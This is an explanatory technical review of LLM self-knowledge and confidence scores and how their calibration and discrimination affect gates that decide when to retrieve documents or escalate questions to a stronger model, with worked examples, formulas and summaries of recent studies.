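# Do better-calibrated self-knowledge scores improve retrieval and escalation decisions?

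## What is a self-knowledge score, and which decisions can it control?

A large language model will usually answer a question whether or not its training equipped it to answer correctly. A self-knowledge score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates whether the model's closed-book answer is correct, or would be if the model gave one. A closed-book answer is one produced without looking anything up. If the score is low, a system can search for documents before answering, or hand the question to a stronger and more expensive model. Otherwise, it can save money by using the model's closed-book answer.

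*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) defines self-knowledge as a model's ability to recognise its own knowledge. The term need not imply anything about consciousness. To test this ability, the researchers have the model answer every question closed-book, mark the answers, and check how well the score separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

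### P(IK) and P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two terms that still appear in this literature. The study, by the AI company Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is a score for an answer the model has already given. The researchers put the question and that answer into a fresh prompt asking whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false, and P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were close to 50% and matched the real success rate poorly. Worked examples mainly improved that match and did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though more for short answers than for long ones.

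P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is computed before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The score is therefore trained to match how often the model answers correctly, so a question it gets right two times in three should score about 0.67.

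They also considered whether a predictor like this might learn only how hard a question is in general, and nothing about the particular model. To check, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's, which is limited evidence that the predictors learn something specific to the model.

### Where scores come from today

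Most current methods belong to one of five kinds.

- Token probabilities. The system reads off the probability that the model gave to each token (word or piece of a word) of its answer and combines them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long.
- Agreement between samples. The system draws several answers to the same question and measures how far they agree, on the intuition, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) puts it, that a confident model gives stable answers.
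- Stated confidence. The prompt asks for a probability along with the answer, and the model writes one.
- Classifiers on internal activations, or probes. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear ones on the model's internal state after it had read the question and before it had written anything, which makes them close relatives of P(IK).
- Trained confidence tokens. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, fine-tuned models to end each answer with a "confident" or an "unconfident" token. The score is the probability of the first divided by the sum of the two.

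Which of these scores a developer can use depends partly on access to the model's internals. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 methods, and 16 needed internal quantities such as token probabilities or hidden states. The other 11 used only generated text, so they also work with models that a company offers only as a paid service. Timing also matters, because a probe on the question gives a score before the model starts to answer, whereas measuring agreement between samples requires generating several full answers.

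### Two gates

A gate is a rule that compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. A retrieval gate typically runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question closed-book and the system computes the score. (With a score like P(IK), the system can skip the answer and compute only the score.)
2. If the score reaches the threshold, the closed-book answer goes to the user.
3. If it falls short, the system runs a search, puts the passages it finds into the prompt and has the model answer again. The second answer replaces the first.

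The escalation gate works the same way except for the third step. In the version that Chuang and colleagues tested, a small model answers each question and scores its own answer. The system returns answers that score at or above the threshold and sends every other question to a much larger model, whose answer is final. They set the threshold by quantile, so that the gate escalated roughly 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the questions, and then plotted accuracy against that share. This arrangement is also called a cascade, which *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) describes as a cheap model deferring to an expensive one on low-confidence queries. "Deferral" and "routing" often mean the same thing, although some routers use only the question, without a first answer.

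Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* currently lists a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a strong model at $8 and $40. At these prices, a 200-token question with a 300-token answer costs about 0.17 cents with the small model and 1.36 cents with the strong one. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a web search at 1 cent, plus the cost of the tokens it returns, so for short questions a search can easily cost more than the small model's answer.

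The gate has a price of its own, because the system pays for the first answer even when it throws that answer away. Write $c$ for the cost of the cheap answer, $C$ for the strong one and $f$ for the share of questions that the gate escalates. The average cost per question is $c + fC$, which is below $C$ only when

$$f < 1 - \frac{c}{C}.$$

At the prices above, and with answers of the same length from both models, the gate saves money if it escalates fewer than seven questions in eight. A retrieval gate that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested on trivia questions also used few calls, running a search for 22% of them and making 1.2 model calls per question on average. But another system in the same comparison, Rowen Hybrid, made over 50 model calls per question and fewer than ten searches. It decides whether to search by checking that answers agree across languages and across models.

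Both gates can also make answers worse. Retrieved passages may be irrelevant or misleading, and the model may follow them. In experiments by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a small Llama model answered 63.6% of 500 TriviaQA trivia questions correctly without retrieval and 61.0% when it retrieved for every question. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that retrieval helped on 23 questions and hurt on 17 in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, for a net gain of six.

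Escalation carries a similar risk, since a stronger model can still miss a question that the weaker one got right. The gate can also fail to escalate when the small model is confidently wrong, which leaves the wrong answer in place. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) built cascades for educational assessment from three companies' models. The cascades cut costs by 49% to 81% and median waiting time by 61% to 82% compared with using the large model throughout. The cascade of Google's Gemini models, whose small member gave poor confidence scores, lost a small but statistically clear amount of scoring quality. The savings may be slightly overstated, because the thresholds came from the same data as the results.

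### Measuring a score on ten questions

Researchers usually judge a score on two properties before applying a gate. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how well the score matches observed accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers that score 0.7 should be right. Both can be computed by hand from the ten invented questions below, six of which the model answers correctly. One column shows an ordinary score that varies by question, and the last column gives every question the same score of 0.60, the model's average accuracy.

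| Question | Closed-book answer | Varying score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | right | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 8 | right | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Questions 1 and 2 outscore all four wrong answers, which gives 8 wins. Questions 4, 5 and 6 each lose to question 3 and beat the other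 three wrong answers, which adds 9. Question 8 beats only questions 9 and 10, which adds 2. The total is 19 wins out of 24, an AUROC of 0.79.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that published AUROCs on factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation of a model that errs 25% of the time, a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 could bring errors down to 5% only by withholding 52% of the right answers along with the wrong ones. Part of an AUROC can also come from shallow cues. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, but prompt length alone reached 0.66.

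For calibration the usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $N$ is the number of questions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average score. If the top five questions go in one bin and the bottom five in another, the top bin has an average score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the bottom bin has an average score of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.40. Both gaps are 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05, which looks excellent.

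If we instead divide the scale into five bins of equal width, with a score on a boundary going to the upper bin, the bins hold 4, 2, 1, 2 and 1 questions from the top down. The gaps are 0.125, 0.325, 0.45, 0.225 and 0.15, and their weighted average is 0.22, although the model and the score haven't changed. Using only ten questions exaggerates the effect. Kim and Kang had at least 734 questions per setting, and when they changed how they estimated ECE, the difference in ECE between the two scores they were comparing moved by only 0.005 to 0.027. Still, an ECE is hard to interpret if the binning isn't reported.

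The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower values are better, and both discrimination and calibration affect the result. For the varying score, the result is 0.17, and more than two fifths of that comes from question 3, the confident mistake.

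The measures give conflicting results for the constant score. All ten questions fall into one bin with an average score of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.60, so the ECE is exactly zero. All 24 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score is 0.24, clearly worse than 0.17. Yona and colleagues use the same example, a fixed 0.6 from a model that is right 60% of the time. *JUCAL* (2026) calls a similar replacement of every score by the average accuracy "absurd" because it discards all information specific to the individual case.

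A gate cannot do much with a constant. Depending on the threshold, it sends all ten questions onward or none. With the varying score and a threshold of 0.5, it sends questions 7 to 10. That catches three of the four wrong answers, where four questions picked at random would catch 1.6 on average. It also puts the right answer to question 8 at risk and lets the mistake on question 3 through. (Whether a second attempt would actually mend the three it caught is a separate matter.)

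### When the measures disagree

Nobody would use the constant score, but real cases are less clear-cut. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, its AUROC was higher than on trivia (0.93 against 0.86), but its Brier score was worse (0.19 against 0.15). The predictor still ranked the questions well, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same chance of a correct answer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which a different method came first on each of AUROC, ECE and the Brier score. The paper describes a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. That seems a strong reading of the averages, since the method with the best ECE had an AUROC only 0.002 below the highest.

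Researchers also disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that every benchmark should report calibration and that AUROC is less useful for deployment, because adding the same amount to all of a model's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged. Whether that inflation changes a gate's decisions depends on how the threshold is set. Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination before calibration, and they prefer the whole curve of errors avoided against right answers lost to any single number. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) gives them some support, since it found that stated confidence was badly calibrated but still modestly useful for choosing which questions to send to retrieval.

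Kim and Kang took a fixed set of answers from five open models on four question sets and scored them in two ways. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.43. Token probability, computed as if the answer had followed the bare question, had 0.57 and 0.31. Stated confidence was therefore better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, while token probability was better calibrated. When they recomputed token probability using the prompt that had actually produced the answer, its AUROC rose to 0.76 and its ECE stayed at 0.31, so it led on both measures. These results don't settle which score would lead to better decisions about what to look up and what to pass on. A score that does lead to better decisions may reflect a better way of reading the model rather than a model with better self-knowledge.

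## Does improving calibration alone change the decisions?

If a developer improves only the calibration of a gate's score, leaving the model and its answers unchanged, the effect on the gate's decisions depends on how the developer chose the threshold. If the developer chose it by trying many values on questions with known answers, the gate will select the same questions as before. If the developer chose a round number such as 0.7 because it ought to mean "70% likely to be right", the gate may select very different ones.

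### Recalibration keeps the order

Developers usually recalibrate a score by passing every value through one function, or map, fitted on labelled questions, whose answers they can mark. Three kinds of map are common. Temperature scaling converts the score to log-odds, divides by a constant and converts the result back to a probability. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds a constant before converting back. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

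Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, so the higher of two scores stays higher. Platt scaling also preserves this order if its slope is positive. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) fitted Platt maps to the stated confidence of eleven small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and all 22 slopes were positive.

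AUROC measures how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Applying a strictly increasing map $g$ to the scores doesn't change it, because if the score $s_i$ on question $i$ is higher than the score $s_j$ on question $j$, then $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$, and equal scores stay equal.

The same reasoning covers the risk-coverage curve, which describes everything a gate can do with a given score. Coverage is the share of questions on which the gate keeps the model's answer, and risk is the share of those kept answers that are wrong. The curve shows how the two change as the threshold moves. A gate with threshold $t$ keeps the answer to question $i$ when $s_i \ge t$. Since

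$$s_i \ge t \iff g(s_i) \ge g(t),$$

a gate that uses the recalibrated scores and the threshold $g(t)$ keeps exactly the same answers. Each gate can therefore keep any set of answers that the other can, and the two curves coincide.

Tuning a threshold means picking the best of these sets by some criterion, such as accuracy within a budget. Recalibration changes neither the available sets nor how well each one does, so tuning picks the same set, and only the threshold's value changes, from $t$ to $g(t)$. (If the developer puts the threshold halfway between two observed scores, recalibration may change the decision for a new question that falls in the gap, but the effect is small.) Decisions based on quantile thresholds, like those Chuang and colleagues used, also stay the same, because recalibration doesn't change which questions are in the lowest-scoring fifth.

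Isotonic regression is a partial exception. It fits a step function, which can turn different scores into ties. These ties can shift the AUROC a little and leave the gate with fewer usable thresholds. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. It adds no new options, because the raw gate could already keep any set of answers that the recalibrated gate can keep.

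### One cutoff before and after

In an invented example, a model answers 300 questions in three groups of 100. Its scores for the groups are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, but its actual accuracies are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.69. Replacing each score with the group's actual accuracy reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.69.

One way to compare gates is to add a point for each right answer a gate keeps, subtract a point for each wrong answer it keeps, and give nothing for each question it passes on.

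| Raw score | Recalibrated score | Points if kept | Raw score, cutoff 0.5 | Recalibrated score, cutoff 0.5 | Either score, tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | +20 | keep | keep | keep |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −20 | keep | pass on | pass on |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −60 | keep | pass on | pass on |
| Total points | | | −60 | +20 | +20 |

With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the raw gate keeps everything and the recalibrated gate keeps only the first group. A developer who tunes the cutoff on labelled questions will set it above 0.8 on the raw scale or above 0.4 on the recalibrated scale, and either cutoff keeps only the first group. Recalibration therefore adds 80 points only if the developer leaves the cutoff at 0.5.

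Even with a fixed cutoff, recalibration sometimes leaves decisions unchanged. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in text. The ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.571, but the AUROC, the decisions at 0.5 and the deferral curve did not change.

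Temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model well if its scores all exceed 0.5 but fewer than half of its answers are right. Shen proves that the ECE of such a model stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy at any temperature. One of the smallest models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was right on 22.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The best temperature left its ECE at 0.283, just above the bound of 0.276, whereas Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than chance, so even the better-calibrated scores could not help a gate tell right answers from wrong ones.

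### When calibration matters

The case for calibration is strongest when nobody can tune the threshold on the questions at hand, or when one score has to serve several purposes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9, the best policy is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. The losses alone determine this threshold, but applying it to a forecast works only if it rains on about 10% of the days when the forecast is 10%.

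A gate can use the same arithmetic. Let a right answer be worth $v$ if the gate keeps it, let a wrong one cost $\ell$, and let passing a question on be worth zero. With a probability $p$ that the answer is right, the gate should keep it when $pv - (1-p)\ell \ge 0$, which gives

$$p \ge \frac{\ell}{v+\ell}.$$

Equal stakes give the cutoff of 0.5 in the table. If a wrong answer becomes three times as costly, the cutoff rises to 0.75. The recalibrated gate then passes on all three groups and scores zero, while the raw gate keeps the first two and loses 200 points. The developer with calibrated scores needs no new experiment when prices change, only a division. (The formula does assume that passing a question on is worth the same for every question, which is a strong assumption for retrieval or escalation.)

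Gopalan and Hu prove this in general. If a score is perfectly calibrated, acting on it as though it were the true probability is at least as good as any other rule that uses only that score, whatever the available actions and payoffs. Only a perfectly calibrated score has this property for every decision. The constant score from the ten-question example has it too, but acting on that score is only the best way to use a score that contains no information. They also prove that the best possible rule on the raw score gives the same payoff as acting on the recalibrated score, so calibration saves the work of finding that rule.

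How much can a decision maker lose by trusting a score that is not calibrated? Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define the calibration decision loss, or CDL, as the largest average payoff that anyone could gain by switching from the raw score to the recalibrated one. "Anyone" covers every decision problem whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, with any number of actions. For outcomes that are either right or wrong,

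$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

The ECE in this bound compares each distinct score with the actual accuracy at that score, without bins. In the three-group example, the worst loss must lie between 0.13 and 0.73 per question. The loss in the table's game is 0.13 once its payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

For a gate with one threshold, the upper limit is often far above the actual loss, because the gate loses only on questions whose raw and recalibrated scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who says 0.4 when the true frequency is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who acts at 0.5 loses nothing. Gopalan and Hu, by contrast, describe a forecast that is always 0.5 when the true chance is slightly higher. Someone betting on the outcome can lose the full 2 ECE. An error of a few points next to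 the threshold can therefore do more harm than a much larger error far from it.

Hu and Wu also compare CDL with U-calibration, a measure that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed in 2023. U-calibration measures how much a decision maker who trusts the score could have gained by acting on the best constant forecast instead. It is a weaker test than CDL. A forecaster who says 0.25 before every failure and 0.75 before every success is badly calibrated but has a U-calibration error of zero, since no constant forecast would have given any decision maker a better result. For a gate, a low U-calibration error means that trusting the score is not much worse than treating every question alike.

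These bounds are hard to apply to published results. The unbinned ECE can change sharply when the scores barely change. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common cases, one always positive and one always negative. A predictor that gives both a score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but if it gives them 0.501 and 0.499, the ECE is almost 0.5. Binning the scores hides this problem but doesn't solve it, and a binned ECE of 0.05 doesn't guarantee a decision loss below 0.10.

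A developer may also need to guarantee that no more than 20% of the answers a gate keeps are wrong. With a perfectly calibrated score, a threshold of 0.8 would be enough. Real scores are only roughly calibrated, and Shen's method relies on 200 labelled questions instead. It counts the errors among the answers that a threshold keeps, then computes the Clopper-Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. Because the developer will try many thresholds and pick the best, Shen divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among all the thresholds tried.

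This calculation depends only on which answers the gate keeps, so applying a strictly increasing map to the scores doesn't change the result. After Platt scaling, the ECEs of Shen's 22 model-task pairs ranged from 0.015 to 0.116, but only three pairs qualified for the 20% guarantee and none for 10%. The guarantee also assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the 200.

The invariance proof assumed a single recalibration map for all questions. If each domain gets its own map, the order of the pooled questions can change. Suppose history answers with a score of 0.8 are right half the time, and chemistry answers with a score of 0.7 are right 65% of the time. Recalibrating each domain separately ranks these chemistry answers above the history ones. No single threshold on the raw scores could have kept the chemistry answers and escalated the history ones. Separate recalibration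 makes this possible because the gate now uses the domain as well as the score, though a separately tuned threshold for each domain would do much the same. The argument also applies to scores from two different models.

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, show how a single map can hide differences between domains. They trained models of three sizes to choose among listed options in general, medical, legal and financial questions, and fitted one temperature per model. For the smallest model, this lowered the pooled ECE from 1.07% to 0.28%. But the ECE rose from 0.17% to 1.13% on medical questions and from 1.50% to 3.06% on financial ones. The model was still overconfident on general questions and had become underconfident on the other two, and the opposite errors cancelled in the shared bins. Yan and Guo recommend a temperature for each domain where the system knows the domain. (Their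 scores come from a whole list of option probabilities. With more than two options, temperature scaling can reorder questions slightly, because the top option's new probability also depends on how the rest is spread.)

Calibrating each task separately doesn't always make a threshold chosen on one task work on another. Shen set thresholds for a 20% error limit on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and reused them on TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a temperature for each task reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the model then answered only 34.8% of the questions instead of 99.4%. Llama3.1-8B remained about 30 points over the limit, Gemma3-4B answered nothing, and the two Qwen models did not improve.

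### Replaying the same answers

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, directly tested a fixed cutoff with Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. The test used 1,852 questions from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue, two datasets of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

For each question, Chhikara prepared a fixed sequence of passages, mixing ones that support the answer with plausible distractors, and split it into three batches. Each model answered four times, first with no passages and then after each batch, and stated its confidence each time. A separate model marked the answers. Chhikara then fitted one isotonic map per model, using only its answers without passages to 4,910 other questions from the two sets.

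The gate then processed the stored answers twice, once with the raw confidence and once with the recalibrated confidence. It returned the current answer if the score was at least 0.7 and otherwise moved to the next batch. If the score was still below 0.7 after the third batch, the gate returned no answer. It abstained if the score was 0.3 or lower and marked the question for escalation if the score was higher. Because the answers and passages were identical in both runs, any difference came from the score.

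In each cell below, the first figure is for raw confidence and the second for recalibrated confidence.

| Question set and model | Accuracy of returned answers (%) | Questions answered (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral | 42.1 → 83.1 | 100.0 → 55.7 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS | 70.9 → 89.0 | 99.6 → 88.5 | 70.7 → 78.7 | 0.44 → 1.43 |
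| HotpotQA, Qwen | 60.9 → 79.9 | 99.9 → 95.0 | 60.9 → 75.9 | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| MuSiQue, Mistral | 15.9 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 7.3 | 15.9 → 3.3 | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS | 49.9 → 80.3 | 91.4 → 36.0 | 45.6 → 28.9 | 1.16 → 2.59 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen | 43.7 → 59.5 | 95.4 → 65.3 | 41.7 → 38.8 | 1.10 → 2.14 |

The accuracy of the returned answers rose in all six cases, by 15.8 to 41.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA but fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue. The recalibrated gate also retrieved more often and answered fewer questions in every case.

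A higher cutoff on the raw scores would have returned the same answers after the same number of retrievals, without recalibration. The isotonic map never decreases, so the raw scores it maps to 0.7 or more are the ones above that cutoff. Chhikara used 0.7 for both raw and recalibrated scores to test whether it means the same thing before and after, and describes the result as a move to a more selective operating point. The experiment therefore doesn't compare recalibration with tuning the raw cutoff.

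Whether the move was an improvement depends heavily on the scoring. Overall accuracy treats a missing answer the same as a wrong one. On MuSiQue, Mistral answered 83.8% of questions wrongly with raw confidence and 4.0% with recalibrated confidence, but its share of right answers also fell by 12.6 percentage points. Suppose a right answer scores one point, no answer scores zero, a wrong answer loses some fraction of a point, and retrieval carries no penalty. By Chhikara's figures, the recalibrated gate then scores higher on MuSiQue once a wrong answer loses more than 0.16 points for Mistral, 0.43 for GPT-OSS and 0.11 for Qwen. If a wrong answer loses at least half a point, the recalibrated gate scores higher in all six cases.

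That was a considerable amount of retrieval, and the gates did not use it well. Always reading all three batches before answering gave the highest overall accuracy in every case, ranging from 83.0% to 89.3% on HotpotQA and from 54.9% to 61.7% on MuSiQue. On average, an extra batch turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and did the reverse 3.6% of the time. When more evidence helps this often, retrieving more may raise accuracy even if the gate selects questions badly. The gains on HotpotQA are therefore weak evidence that the recalibrated score picked out the questions that needed retrieval.

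A recalibrated score of 0.7 also did not reliably mean a 70% chance of being correct. Among the answers that the recalibrated gate returned on MuSiQue, 45.5% of Mistral's and 59.5% of Qwen's were correct. One likely reason is that Chhikara pooled the two question sets when fitting each map. About three quarters of the calibration questions came from HotpotQA, where Mistral answered 39.1% correctly without passages, compared with 10.6% on MuSiQue. A single map converts a stated 95% to the same score on both sets, so that score will tend to be too high on MuSiQue, the harder set.

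A second problem appeared as evidence accumulated. Chhikara fitted the maps on answers given without passages and applied them unchanged at every later step. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, again with the raw score first.

| Batches read | Mistral | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
| 1 | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
| 2 | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
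| 3 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

After the third batch, recalibration made things worse for all three models. The passages had made the answers much more accurate, but the recalibration maps still corrected for the overconfidence the models had shown without passages. Mistral stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on 2,293 of the 2,457 questions at this stage, and 78.9% of those answers were right. The map lowered their average score from 0.93 to 0.56, well below the cutoff.

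This probably explains much of Mistral's collapse on MuSiQue. The recalibrated gate used an average of 2.92 of the three possible batches of evidence per question, but then withheld most of its answers. It returned correct answers to 3.3% of the questions, compared with 54.9% for a system that always reads all three batches.

Results may differ with real retrieval because Chhikara's sequences contained the passages that the datasets label as supporting the answer, and a live search engine may not find them. Chhikara also did not check the automatic marking against human judgments.

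### Low calibration error and useful rankings

If recalibration can change ECE without changing the ranking, then comparing the ECEs of different scores shouldn't reveal much about how well they rank answers. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) provide an example in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They scored 10,705 answers from a small Gemma model, 81% of which were right. Nearly all the questions were reading questions with the relevant passage supplied. For each score, they looked for a threshold at which at least 95% of the accepted answers were correct.

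| Score | ECE | AUROC | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal activations | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Model asked to judge its answer in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Off-the-shelf model built to output probabilities | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

The three scores with the lowest ECE allowed almost no automation. Two of them took only 8 and 13 distinct values and clustered near the model's average accuracy, much like the constant score. The probe had three times their ECE but accepted most of the answers. Platt scaling reduced its ECE to 0.006 without changing its AUROC. When Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling to every score they tested, all the ECEs fell to 0.020 or less, and the remaining differences came mainly from how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. The comparison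 favours the probe in one respect, because it was trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of questions and the other three scores were not.

The family of models that Yan and Guo trained shows a milder version of this. The largest had the highest pooled ECE, at 1.00%, compared with 0.64% and 0.27% for the two smaller ones. But when each model deferred the fifth of the questions on which it was least confident, the largest was right on 94.7% of the rest, compared with 93.2% and 92.5%. The largest was also more accurate to begin with, but its confidence scores still ranked its answers best after Yan and Guo corrected for that. Calibration therefore failed to identify the best model for deferral, although all three ECEs are small, so none of the models was badly calibrated.

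Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, examined whether ECE and AUROC were related across nine open models and three sets of reasoning problems. For their proposed score, the average correlation between a model's ECE and its AUROC was −0.147, which they call negligible. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the probability of the whole written response, including the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.50, while a variant of their own score had an AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.22. The whole-response probability was poorly calibrated because the probability of a long text is close to zero whether or not the answer is right. It still ranked answers well because wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning, and therefore with even lower probabilities. That advantage shrank where right and wrong responses had similar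 lengths.

A good ranking still needs a suitable threshold, and a threshold that works on one dataset may not work on another. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe to six new question sets, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Choosing a new threshold on the new answers could restore 95% accuracy, but the gate then accepted only 20.7% of them, and making that choice required knowing which answers were right.

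## What must a score predict for retrieval or escalation to pay?

A self-knowledge score describes only the model's closed-book answer, but a gate has to choose between that answer and the one retrieval or escalation would produce. If the model would still be wrong after reading the retrieved passages, the search costs money without correcting the answer. So a score can accurately describe what the model knows and still be a poor guide to which questions to pass on.

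### Four outcomes

Suppose a developer has a system answer every question twice, first closed-book and then after retrieval or escalation, and marks each answer right or wrong. Each question then has one of four outcomes. The counts here are invented.

| Closed-book answer | Second answer | Outcome | Benefit | Questions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | both right | 0 | 400 |
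| right | wrong | harm | −1 | 100 |
| wrong | right | rescue | +1 | 200 |
| wrong | wrong | both wrong | 0 | 300 |

The benefit is the correctness of the second answer minus that of the first, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model gets 50% of these questions right without retrieval. Retrieving for every question raises that to 60%, because it corrects 200 wrong answers and makes 100 right answers wrong. On the other 700 questions, the gate's decision affects only the cost.

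*Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) defines benefit the same way and groups cases by both benefit and the model's uncertainty. A gate that retrieves only when confidence is low misses the confident wrong answers that retrieval would correct. It also retrieves for uncertain answers that were right, and retrieval makes some of them wrong.

### The optimal rule

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the true probabilities that the first and second models, respectively, answer question $x$ correctly. Let $c$ be the cost of calling the second model, on a scale where a wrong answer counts as 1.

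If the gate keeps the first answer, the expected loss is $1 - p_1(x)$. If it escalates, the expected loss is $1 - p_2(x) + c$. Escalating is better when the second quantity is smaller, which means

$$p_2(x) - p_1(x) > c.$$

The total loss is an average over questions, and each decision affects only its own question, so a rule that makes the best choice on every question is the best rule overall.

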